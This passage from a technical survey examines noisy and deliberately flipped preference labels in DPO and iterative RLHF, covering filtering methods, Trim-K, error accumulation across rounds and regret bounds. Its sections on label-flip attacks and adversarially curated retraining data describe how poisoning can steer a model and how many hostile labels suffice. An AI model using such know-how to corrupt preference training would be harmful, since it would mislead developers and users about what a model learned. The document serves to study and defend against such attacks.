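| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest reward gaps, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Smallest reward gaps, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
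| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect pairs beat flipping them in 11 of the 12 comparisons. If 60% of the flagged labels are wrong, flipping them all leaves 40% of them wrong, while removing them leaves none. Flipping a label also can't fix a bad pair. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had flagged, many of the prompts were just greetings, vague questions or requests for product descriptions with no product data. Some of the flagged labels were correct.

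Removal by majority vote did best on all four datasets. It raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of loss and dataset, including all those with rDPO and IPO, so cleaning helps even with a robust loss. With four other base models, it helped every time on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF but in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from catching wrong labels. One method in the benchmark ignores labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags. It scored 6.72 on HH-RLHF and 7.03 on SafeRLHF, well above no cleaning, so better prompts probably account for part of the gain. Yeh and Li also point out that without true labels they can't measure how many good pairs a method discards.

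### Semi-DPO

Semi-DPO combines a committee of reward models with the judgment of the model being trained. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Learning from Noisy Preferences* for image generation and tested it only on that task. One image can have better composition but worse texture than another, and a single label doesn't show this conflict. They therefore checked 851,293 human-labelled pairs of images with five reward models and accepted a label only if all five agreed with it, which was the case for about 21% of the pairs.

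Unanimity is a harsh standard. Even if every human label were correct, five independent judges with 73% accuracy would all agree with only 21% of them. Semi-DPO recovers some of the rest through self-training:

1. Train the image model on the accepted pairs.
2. Use the sign of its margin to relabel the remaining pairs, and the size of the margin as a measure of confidence. An image model builds a picture by removing noise in many steps, and it gets a separate margin at each step.
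3. Keep the new labels above a confidence threshold, which varies over the steps, and retrain on them together with the accepted pairs.

Two passes over the same images raised the ImageReward score from 0.57 to 0.82, but ImageReward is one of the five judges, so the gain partly measures agreement with the filter. The score from MPS, which is not one of the judges, also rose from 13.04 to 13.51, with nearly all of the gain in the first pass. GenEval tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions. On this test, Semi-DPO scored 47.3 with an older base model, compared with 43.0 for the image version of DPO. With a newer base model, the scores were 58.4 and 58.0.

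### When the filter shares the model's mistakes

Random flips are easy for a policy-based filter to find, because a policy trained on mostly correct labels contradicts most of the flipped ones, which gives them a high loss. But a label can also have a high loss because the question is hard or the annotator holds a minority view.

Dropping high-loss pairs can remove real minority preferences even when no labels are flipped. Suppose 90% of people choose the same answer on half of the pairs, and 60% do on the other half. A policy that has learned these shares exactly gives its highest losses to the minority choices, which are 25% of all labels. Dropping the top 20% by loss removes every minority choice on the 90% pairs and three quarters of those on the 60% pairs. The 90% pairs then look unanimous, and the 60% majority becomes 86%. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO term partly so that the model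 doesn't discriminate against minorities. That term softens the loss, but the filter still removes whole pairs.

Systematic error is worse, because the filter then removes the correct labels. When the chemistry paragraph misleads annotators, only 31% of labels correctly favour the ten-minute egg answer, and a policy trained on these labels gives that 31% the higher loss. If the filter removes a fifth of the labels on such pairs, all the removed labels are correct, and the majority for the wrong answer grows from 69% to 86%.

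RE-PO can wrongly judge a careful annotator unreliable in the same way. Suppose the policy gives confident answers a 70% chance of being better, and one annotator always picks the plain answer, correctly. Each full update multiplies the estimated odds that this annotator is reliable by $0.3/0.7$. If the estimated probability starts at 0.9 and the policy is held fixed, it falls to 0.79, 0.62 and then 0.41. Once it is below one half, training reverses the annotator's labels. In practice the updates are smaller and the policy also learns from this annotator, so the outcome depends on whether the policy or the reliability estimate changes faster.

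PLC-DPO judges each margin relative to a running average, so it can count a pair as evidence of a flip even when the policy agrees with the pair's label. This happens, for example, to a pair with a margin of 0.5 when the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. Even a perfectly labelled dataset has pairs below the average, and they are often the hard ones. Cho and colleagues report that the method was stable when they checked for self-confirmation.

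Whether such mistakes grow depends on their source. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) points out that nearly random machine-made labels partly cancel out because they push the model in opposite directions. Labels that follow the labeller's own preferences don't cancel out, and *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that treating them as truth can pull a model towards those preferences and away from people's. Most of the evidence for filters comes from randomly flipped labels, so it reveals little about this risk.

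A committee of other models helps only if its members don't share the same bias. Human checks, as in RLTHF, provide evidence that doesn't depend on any model. With a fixed dataset, a developer can also have people relabel a random sample of the discarded pairs to estimate how many were good. The same problem recurs in every round when filters are applied to newly generated responses.

### Trimming against deliberate flips

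Someone who flips labels on purpose may choose pairs that no filter would flag. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) therefore propose Trim-K, which removes the $K$ pairs whose labels would do the most damage if someone had flipped them. It doesn't try to find the labels that were actually flipped.

For log-linear policies, this damage is easy to calculate before training. The gradients for a correct and a reversed label point in opposite directions, and their weights add up to one, so a flip always changes the pair's gradient by $\beta v$, where $v$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The size of that change, $s = \beta\|v\|$, is the pair's score. It depends on neither the label nor the current policy, so a mistaken policy can't affect the trimming.

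With $N$ pairs and at most $K$ flips, the gradient after trimming differs from the gradient on the full clean dataset by at most

$$B + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

Here $B$ is the bias from discarding good data, and $\delta$ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. The guarantee fails if $K$ is smaller than the true number of flips, and a $K$ larger than that number discards more good data.

The guarantee doesn't show that trimming is better than plain DPO. If $S$ is the sum of the $K$ removed scores, Yang and colleagues bound the bias $B$ by $(K\delta + S)/N$. But $K$ flips can shift plain DPO's gradient by at most $S/N$, which is smaller than that bound. Trimming helps only when $B$ is well below its bound.

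In their main experiment, they trained a small log-linear policy on fixed text features of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped, and measured its KL divergence from a policy trained on clean labels. When the flips fell on exactly the highest-scoring pairs, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. A softer version, which gives those pairs less weight instead of removing them, reduced it to 0.064. When the flips were chosen to steer the policy towards a particular target, Trim-K with an added penalty for moving away from the reference policy reached 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. In tests with fewer flips, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack.

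## How an error in one round reaches the next

Filtering, relabelling and trimming act on the pairs in one dataset. In repeated training, deleting a wrongly labelled pair after the round does not undo its effect, because the policy has already been trained on it and generates the responses for the next batch.

An error in one round can reach later rounds through the reference model and starting weights, the responses the policy samples, the labeller or reward model, and pairs whose two responses grow more alike. Whether the error fades or grows depends mostly on whether later rounds repeat it.

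### The routes between rounds

When the new policy becomes the next reference, the KL penalty measures change from a policy that already contains the last round's mistakes. Suppose the four-minute and ten-minute egg answers start out equally probable, and a bad round makes the four-minute answer 2.7 times as probable as the other. In the next round, the penalty resists a return to the old balance much as it resists a further move away. If the original model stays the reference, the penalty pulls the policy back toward the old balance. But because training rarely runs to the optimum, a policy that starts from last round's weights can keep an old mistake even if the reference never changes.

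A mistake in one round reaches the next through sampling, because annotators can't choose answers that the policy no longer produces. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Wrong labels change the policy, which determines what situations the learner observes, so they can affect what it learns about its environment even though those observations are correct.

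A reward model that labels several rounds makes the same mistakes in each. Retraining it helps less if the new version starts from the old weights or reuses the old preference pairs. With self-labelling, the policy that learned the mistake also labels the next responses.

The last route doesn't depend on a mistake. As the policy improves, its worst responses disappear and the remaining ones become harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer the worse response 27% of the time when the gap is one point, but 45% of the time when it is 0.2, however careful they are. At the smaller gap, finding the better response with the same confidence takes more than 20 times as many labels. Bias also has more effect when the gap is small. If annotators give longer responses a bonus of 0.3 points, a shorter response that is one point better still wins 67% of the votes, but one that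 is 0.2 points better wins only 48%. Pairing the best of several responses with the worst slows this down, but it can't help much once all the responses are similar.

### Adding up the rounds

Suppose that each round reaches the exact optimum of its objective, uses the same $\beta$, and takes the previous policy as its reference. If $r_t$ is the reward learned in round $t$, the closed-form solution of the KL-penalised objective gives

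$$\pi_t(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\,\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_t(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) derives this step for iterative DPO and proves that every round brings the policy closer to the best one if the labels reflect the true preferences. To see what happens when they don't, replace $\pi_{t-1}$ with its own formula, and continue back to the first reference $\pi_0$. The normalising constants merge into one, and after $T$ rounds

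$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x,y)\Big)$$

The policy therefore depends on the sum of all the rewards it ever learned. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, identify this repeated update as policy mirror descent, a standard method in reinforcement learning. For two responses $a$ and $b$, the sum takes a simple form:

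$$\log\frac{\pi_T(a \mid x)}{\pi_T(b \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t(x,a) - r_t(x,b)\big]$$

Exact optimisation is a strong assumption, but part of the result holds without it. DPO's margin in each round is $\beta$ times the change in log-odds since the previous policy, so the margins add up over rounds to $\beta$ times the total change. Exact optimisation is needed only to make each margin equal the difference in learned reward.

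If $\pi_0$ stays the reference in every round, the optimum in round $T$ is proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(r_T/\beta)$, which includes only the latest reward. Errors from earlier rounds then matter only if they carried over into $r_T$. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes fixed and updated references as different targets. A fixed reference leads to the best policy near the starting model, while updating the reference each round lets the policy move as far from that model as the rewards push it.

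### Errors that cancel

In a simple example, the first reference model assigns equal probability to two responses, and the better one has a true reward 0.2 points higher. In each round, the learned reward gap differs from the true gap by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, independent of earlier rounds. After one round, there is a 25% chance that the policy makes the worse response more likely than the better one.

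After $T$ rounds, the true gap has contributed $0.2T$ to the sum, while the errors have a combined standard deviation of only $0.3\sqrt{T}$, because some are positive and others negative. The chance of the wrong order is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.2\,\sqrt{T}}{0.3}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It falls to 9% after four rounds and 2% after nine. The accumulated error actually grows, from a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.9, but the contribution of the true gap grows faster, from 0.2 to 1.8.

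This averaging is a known benefit of KL-regularised updates. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) credits the result to Vieillard and colleagues (2020). But *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) stresses that the errors cancel only under specific conditions. One sufficient condition is that each round's error averages zero given everything before it. This condition fails when a reward model carries over mistakes from the previous round's model.

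Partial overlap between rounds already removes most of the benefit. The table gives the chance of the wrong order in the same example for different correlations between the errors of any two rounds:

| Rounds | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Same error every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 12% | 21% | 25% |
| 9 | 2% | 19% | 25% |

With a correlation of 0.5, no number of rounds brings the chance below 17%. *StaQ* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with a small set of possible actions, gives reason to expect such correlation, since successive rounds often reuse the same network and their datasets overlap. In its tests, the average of recent errors still fell below the latest error as training went on. Those tests used simple environments with numerical rewards, so they provide little evidence about how correlated preference errors are across rounds of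 language model training.

Random label flips contribute to $r_t$ in two ways. The set of wrong labels varies from batch to batch, and the error from this variation can average out. The flips also shrink the learned gap in every round, and extra rounds offset this shrinkage more fully for some pairs than for others. With 20% flips, a pair with a 90% preference reaches a total learned gap of 2.09 after two rounds, close to the 2.20 it reaches after one clean round. A pair with a 99% preference reaches only 2.70 after two rounds, compared with 4.60 after one clean round.

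### Errors that add up

Now suppose the learned gap has the same bias of −0.3 in every round, perhaps because the worse response is longer and annotators like length. The learned gap is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, each round lowers the log-odds of the better response by one. Counting only these two responses, its share changes like this:

| Rounds | No bias | Bias of −0.1 | Bias of −0.3 |
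|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 95% | 5% |

A constant bias in the feedback reverses a preference if it is larger than the true gap between two responses, and repeated training then makes the policy increasingly certain of the wrong answer. A smaller bias only delays the right outcome. Pairs with large gaps can therefore improve while pairs with small gaps get worse in the same run, so an average score may hide the damage for several rounds.

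An isolated bad round is less harmful. If only the first round has the bias of −0.3, the share of the better response is 27% after one round, 73% after two and 95% after three. That round permanently leaves the log-odds three units lower than they would otherwise be, but each clean round adds two, so the effect on the share shrinks.

That recovery depends on the policy still writing the better response often enough to learn about it. If the policy draws two responses independently, the chance of getting one better and one worse response is 50% at the start. Under the constant bias, it falls to 39%, 21% and 9% after the first, second and third rounds. Even if accurate annotators then replaced the biased ones, most pairs would contain two versions of the same answer. After the third round, eight samples have a 68% chance of containing no better response.

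More training on the same batch doesn't solve this. Shu and colleagues show that a method limited to its stored responses falls short of the optimum of the regularised objective by at least $\beta\log(1/P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the ideal policy gives to those responses. Only new samples can reduce this minimum shortfall. If the ideal policy puts 90% of its probability on responses missing from the batch, the shortfall is at least 0.23 points at $\beta = 0.1$.

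Optimal responses can also become rare when every reward is correct. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to see an optimal response. They construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six samples, and train the model with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that PPO builds on. The average reward rises from the start, but the optimal response first becomes exponentially rarer because the policy moves towards responses that are good but not optimal. A fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak for the policy to get close to the optimum, and a weak penalty takes effect only after most of the coverage is gone.

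Replacing the reference with the latest policy after each round allows a strong penalty in every round. The penalty keeps the policy near a model that still writes the optimal response, and the successive small moves reach the optimum. This result assumes correct rewards. If the rewards have the same bias in every round, the small moves lead just as reliably to the policy with the highest biased reward.

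### A weaker penalty with every round

If every round produces the same reward $r$, the exponent after $T$ rounds is $Tr/\beta$, or $r/(\beta/T)$. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore give the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.033$. The KL penalty relative to the first reference is three times weaker, even though $\beta$ stayed at 0.1 in every round.

Small mistakes in the reward then have large effects. At $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a response by a tenth of a point produces a factor of 2.7 in one round, 20 after three rounds and about 22,000 after ten. This can happen even if the reward becomes no less accurate between rounds.

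Over-optimising one imperfect reward can make the win rate fall over several rounds, which may look like accumulating label noise. Suppose true quality and reward error are independent and normally distributed over the first model's responses, with equal variance. Each round then raises average true quality and average error by equal amounts, so half the gain in learned reward is spurious. True quality still improves in this simple case, but it can stall or fall if no better responses remain or if the highest scores come mainly from errors.

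Comparing the noisy repeated run with two others helps separate the causes. The first has the same number of rounds but no added label flips, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) includes this comparison. The second is a single round at $\beta/T$ on the average of the learned rewards, which should match the repeated run if the weaker penalty explains the result.

A developer can also average errors without weakening the penalty. Nine rounds at $\beta = 0.9$ have the same total strength as one round at 0.1, but they use nine independent estimates of the reward instead of one. *Geometric Value Iteration* gives rounds with larger errors a larger $\beta$, so their rewards count for less in the sum. In its setting, early rounds tend to have the largest errors.

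### Retraining on the outputs people choose

The same accumulation occurs when a model trains on outputs that people have picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop modelled on image generators such as Midjourney, where a user is shown several images and picks one. The next model learns to imitate the picked images, without access to the rejected images or any reward score.

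In their model, each choice is among $K$ outputs, and an output with reward $r$ is picked with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. When $K$ is very large, the new model's distribution is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

This is the KL-regularised update with $\beta = 1$, so $t$ rounds of picking and retraining amount to one round of RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a result for any $K$ of at least two:

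$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward within reach of the first model. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance of $e^r$, because choosing among equally good outputs achieves nothing. Over many rounds the expected value reaches its maximum and the variance vanishes. The model then produces only outputs with the top reward, and everything slightly less popular is gone.

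With two egg answers and $K = 2$, the arithmetic is short. Let $p$ be the share of ten-minute answers and $q$ the probability that a person picks the ten-minute answer over the other. The ten-minute answer is chosen if both samples contain it, or if one does and the person picks it, so

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,q = p + p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

Random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ multiply $2q-1$ by $1-2\varepsilon$, so 20% flips shrink each step to 60% of what it would have been from the same starting share. The three-point bonus for the chemistry paragraph lowers $q$ from 90% to 31% and reverses the direction:

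| Rounds | No errors | 20% random flips | Three-point bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 62% | 40% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 96% | 83% | 23% |

Ferbach and colleagues showed how a bias can emerge from a scorer that seems neutral. They trained an image model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. In each of ten rounds, the model produced 50,000 images, and simulated choices kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing almost only aeroplanes, as intended.

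In the next experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the mix of classes became more and more uneven as the average reward steadily rose. A quality check that is easier to pass for some kinds of content can therefore make a model stop producing the rest.

Other work extends the loop to several parties. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) study a loop in which a model's owner filters the outputs first and the public chooses among the rest. They prove that no such procedure based on Bradley-Terry choices can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and remove the dependence on the starting model. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies models that train on one another's outputs. It finds that a larger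 share of human-chosen data consistently improves long-run alignment when there is only one model, but can worsen it when there are several, because each model also absorbs preferences that shaped the others.

### Choices that work against the users

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, ask what happens when some of the choices don't reflect what users want. A share $\phi$ of the choices follows a different reward $\tilde r$, while the rest follow the users' reward $r$. Their bounds on the change in $\mathbb{E}[e^r]$ from one round to the next contain two terms, which are, up to positive scale factors,

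$$(1-\phi)\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \phi\,\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}[e^{r}, e^{\tilde r}]$$

The first term is the progress from honest choices. The covariance measures whether the corrupt choices also tend to favour outputs that users like. If the corrupt choices are completely random, $\tilde r$ is constant and the covariance is zero, so progress continues more slowly. If the covariance is positive, the corrupt choices help. If it is negative, progress may stop or reverse, and Wei and Zhang can no longer guarantee that the model approaches the users' optimum.

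The lemma uses the covariance over the current model's outputs, so the covariance can change as the model does. For instance, if answers in round one are poor, longer ones may generally be better, and a bias toward length does no harm. By round five, the answers may be complete and extra length may only add padding, so the same bias would favor worse answers.

The two-answer formula shows how many hostile choices it takes. If a share $\phi$ of people always pick the worse answer and the others pick the better one with probability $q$, the model moves in the right direction only while

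$$\phi < \frac{2q-1}{2q}$$

The limit is 44% for a preference of 90%, 17% for a preference of 60%, and 9% for a preference of 55%. An attack too small to affect the early rounds may therefore succeed later, when the remaining answers are close in quality.

Wei and Zhang tested their theory on CIFAR-10, with simulated users who ranked the ten classes by preference. An image of the favourite class scored 10 points, and an image of the least liked class scored 1. The model produced 50,000 images per round and trained on the 25,000 that a reward model selected. With correct labels, the favourite class made up a growing share of the images. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the two favourite classes still made up a reasonable share, but the average reward rose only slightly and then fluctuated. Results also varied a lot between runs.

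When an attacker chose which 20% of the labels to flip, the model mainly produced the three least liked classes after several rounds. After the first round, the average reward was between 5.5 and 5.6 for most of the attacks, compared with 6.4 for correct labels. A model that produced all ten classes equally would score 5.5, so most of the attacks had done little more than cancel the progress from training by then. The average fell in later rounds under the attack that Wei and Zhang followed for the most rounds.

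The fluctuations under random flips are larger than the theory suggests, probably because the labels trained a reward model, which then selected all the images. The model's mistakes depended on which labels were flipped, but within a round they applied to every image of the same kind. Random errors in the labels therefore became a systematic error in the selection, at least until the next round.

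### Why original data are not enough

A common remedy for unstable retraining is to mix real data into every round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this keeps the model near the original distribution if the share of chosen outputs in the training data stays below $1/K$. In their confidence experiment, the ten classes stayed roughly balanced when two thirds of the training images were real, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

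Wei and Zhang found that mixing in real data did not protect against hostile choices. It moved the class shares back towards those of the real dataset, but not towards what users preferred. In their theory, the guaranteed reward can be lower than that of the real data alone when the covariance is negative.

In the egg example, suppose half of every training set comes from the original data, in which the two answers are equally common, and the other half comes from people's choices. The share of ten-minute answers then settles at 68% with correct choices, 61% when 20% of choices are flipped at random, and 41% with the three-point bonus. Without the original data, it would approach 100% in the first two cases and zero in the third. The original data contain no information about which answer is better, so they limit both the damage from biased choices and the benefit from good ones.

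For the same reason, returning to the first reference model can't correct a labeller's bias, although it stops the bias from adding up over rounds. Correcting it requires new evidence about preferences that doesn't share the bias.

### Guarantees against a limited number of flips

The examples so far assume a particular pattern of errors. Theory can also bound the damage from the worst possible pattern, usually in terms of regret. Regret is the total gap in performance, over all $n$ comparisons, between the best policy and the policies the learner used. If regret grows more slowly than $n$, the average gap per comparison goes to zero.

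Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that updates its policy after every comparison. An adversary sees each correct label and may reverse up to $C$ of them in total. With high probability, the regret of their method is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\alpha}} + \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha}\right)$$

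where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. The learner tries to improve the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary average. The first term is the price of learning from noisy but honest comparisons, and the second is the price of the flips.

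The second term is linear in $C$, so each flip does at most a fixed amount of harm, however many rounds follow. The method limits every label's influence by giving less weight to comparisons whose outcomes differ in features the learner knows little about, because those comparisons would otherwise have the most influence. It sets these weights before it sees the labels. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) developed the idea for a simpler setting without sequences of actions.

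With a fixed number of flips, the average regret still vanishes. If the adversary can instead reverse a constant fraction $\varepsilon$ of all labels, then $C = \varepsilon n$, and dividing the bound by $n$ at $\alpha = 1$ leaves

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \varepsilon\right)$$

up to constants and logarithms. More comparisons shrink the first part but not the second. With 1% of labels flipped, the sum in brackets is 0.020 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.011 after a million, and it never falls below 0.01.

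A better method could not remove this floor. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 60% of the time. If an adversary flips 10% of all labels, each from A to B, the labels split evenly, and no method can use them to determine which response is better. A few more flips make B look better. In general, an adversary who controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels can hide every preference within $\varepsilon$ of an even split. Random flips at the same 10% rate would reduce 60% only to 58%, and the preference could still be detected with enough labels.

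Earlier theory also suggests that linear growth in $C$ is close to the best possible, based on a lower bound by Gupta and colleagues cited in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022). For fixed datasets with a corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the best guarantees in related problems also contain an error proportional to $\varepsilon$. In some guarantees for preference data, the error grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is 10% when $\varepsilon = 1\%$.

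The constants in Ni and Lai's bound limit its practical use. With rewards between −1 and 1, regret can't exceed 2 per comparison. For $d = 10$, $\kappa = 0.2$ and 5% adversarial flips, the corruption term alone is about 2.5 per comparison before counting the hidden factors, so the bound guarantees nothing. A language model has far more than ten relevant features. The method needs an upper limit on $C$ in advance. It also compares every outcome with the same fixed example, which is different from DPO's reference model.

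The experiments used an artificial task with nine possible strategies, 6,000 comparisons and $\alpha = 0.2$. With 20 flipped labels, the average regret ranged from 2,603 to 2,700 across four kinds of attack, about half the regret of a version without the weights. A method that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than either, because it explored less. But its confidence region, the set of rewards it still treated as plausible, no longer contained the true reward when enough labels were flipped. This happened in all ten trials with 80 flips, which is only 1.3% of the labels.

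### Several imperfect sources

Using more annotators is an obvious defence, and Shi and colleagues work out when it helps. Each of $M$ sources labels every comparison. A source's probability of preferring a response may differ from the ideal probability, though the source need not be random or hostile. For each source, these differences add up to at most $\omega$ over all $n$ comparisons.

If the learner knows how its environment responds to its actions, the method's regret grows like $\sqrt{n/M} + \omega$. This assumption suits a language model, since adding a word to a text has a known result. Provably, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the larger of $\sqrt{n/M}$ and $\omega$, apart from factors such as the number of features. Extra sources reduce random variation, but not a bias they may all share.

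For comparison, take 10,000 comparisons, four sources, and either $C$ or $\omega$ equal to 20. Leaving out constants, features and logarithms gives these orders of magnitude:

| Setting | Growth of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ni and Lai, one source with $C$ flips, $\alpha = 1$ | $\sqrt{n} + C$ | 120 |
| Shi and colleagues' method, $M$ sources | $\sqrt{n/M} + \omega$ | 70 |
| Lower limit for any method, $M$ sources | $\max(\sqrt{n/M},\, \omega)$ | 50 |
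| A learner that ignores the bias, bad case | $\omega\sqrt{n}$, at most $n$ | 2,000 |

Ni and Lai define their budget as the number of reversed labels, whereas Shi and colleagues add up shifts in probability. Under the second definition, a source that shifts every preference by one percentage point uses up a budget of 100 over 10,000 comparisons. With four sources, bias becomes the larger term once $\omega$ exceeds about 50, an average shift of only half a percentage point. Beyond that, adding more sources of the same kind improves the worst case little.

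The last row of the table is for a learner that averages all the labels and allows only for random noise. Early biased labels lead it to a wrong estimate, and its confidence set becomes too small to include the true value. It then acts on the wrong estimate for many rounds, so the bias can increase its total loss by as much as $\omega\sqrt{n}$ instead of $\omega$.

Random flips at a constant rate also exhaust the budget in this framework. With 20% flips, a 90% preference appears as 74%. This shift of 16 percentage points occurs on every such comparison, so $\omega$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound no longer guarantees anything useful. But a loss such as rDPO can remove this shift if the flip rate is known. The worst-case bounds are loose for random errors because they cover any pattern of errors within the budget, including a bias that looks like a real preference.

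## Whether single-round corrections still work in later rounds

rDPO cancels random flips pair by pair. The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the responses, so a developer can use the same loss in round five as in round one, as long as the assumed flip rate is still right and the flips are still random. The other corrections have conditions of their own, and a second round puts most of them in doubt:

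| Assumption | Where it matters | What changes after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| One known flip rate | cDPO, rDPO | The rate may be different for the new responses |
| Flips unrelated to content | cDPO, rDPO, Dr. DPO | A reward model or the policy repeats its mistakes on similar responses |
| Varied responses | rDPO's error bound | The improved policy writes fewer kinds of answer |
| Margins that expose wrong labels | Dr. DPO, ROPO, FA-DPO, RE-PO | A new reference sets every margin back to zero |
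| A sound reference model | All of them | The new reference contains last round's mistakes |

The loss of variety increases the amount of data needed. In the bound by Chowdhury and colleagues, the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the variance of the responses' features, in the direction where the starting policy varies least. A policy that gives each egg answer half the time has a variance of 0.25 on the feature "recommends ten minutes". Once it recommends ten minutes 95% of the time, the variance falls to 0.0475, and the bound requires about five times as many pairs.

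The margin reset affects every method that flags suspicious pairs. One such method, Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO, gives each pair a weight from 1 (keep the label) to 0 (reverse it), depending on how strongly the policy contradicts the label. When 10% to 30% of labels were randomly flipped, 17% to 42% of the pairs it flagged after one pass over the data had flipped labels, compared with 24% to 50% after a second pass. Iterative DPO often makes only one pass over each round's pairs, so these methods may be at their least reliable in every round. Measuring margins against the first reference model would keep what the policy learned in earlier rounds, including its mistakes.

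### Closer pairs and the flip rate

Whether the flip rate rises over the rounds depends partly on what counts as a flip. As the policy improves, its responses become closer in quality, and more labels favour the worse one. Gao and colleagues define these labels as errors, so by their definition the error rate rises, but in the two-stage model they are ordinary disagreement, and $\varepsilon$ may not have changed.

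rDPO needs the two-stage rate. Suppose 55% of people prefer one answer and nothing reverses their choices. A developer who counts most of the minority as errors and sets $\varepsilon = 0.4$ will turn that 55% preference into 75%.

The rate of real reversals could rise too, because close comparisons take more attention. Longer answers could also raise it, since Xu and colleagues expect more flips on long texts.

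The closest thing to a measurement comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds on its own judgments, pairing the responses it scored highest and lowest. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold, and the two responses' internal representations became more alike.

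If these scores behaved like log-odds, a ninefold smaller gap would turn a 90% preference into a 56% one, and the share of labels favouring the worse response would rise from 10% to 44%. But labelling errors could also shrink the average gap. The model itself decided which response was better, and each pair it got wrong entered the average with a negative gap. If wrong labels rose from zero to 44%, the average would shrink ninefold even if the responses stayed equally far apart. The growing similarity suggests that at least some of the convergence is real. There appear to be no direct measurements of the flip rate in successive rounds.

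The same team widened the gap by taking rejected responses from the initial model when those scored lower, and chosen responses from a provisional next-round model when those scored higher. With similar computing time, this method had a 29.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. Wider gaps make random mistakes less likely, but such pairs contain little information about how the current policy's own answers compare.

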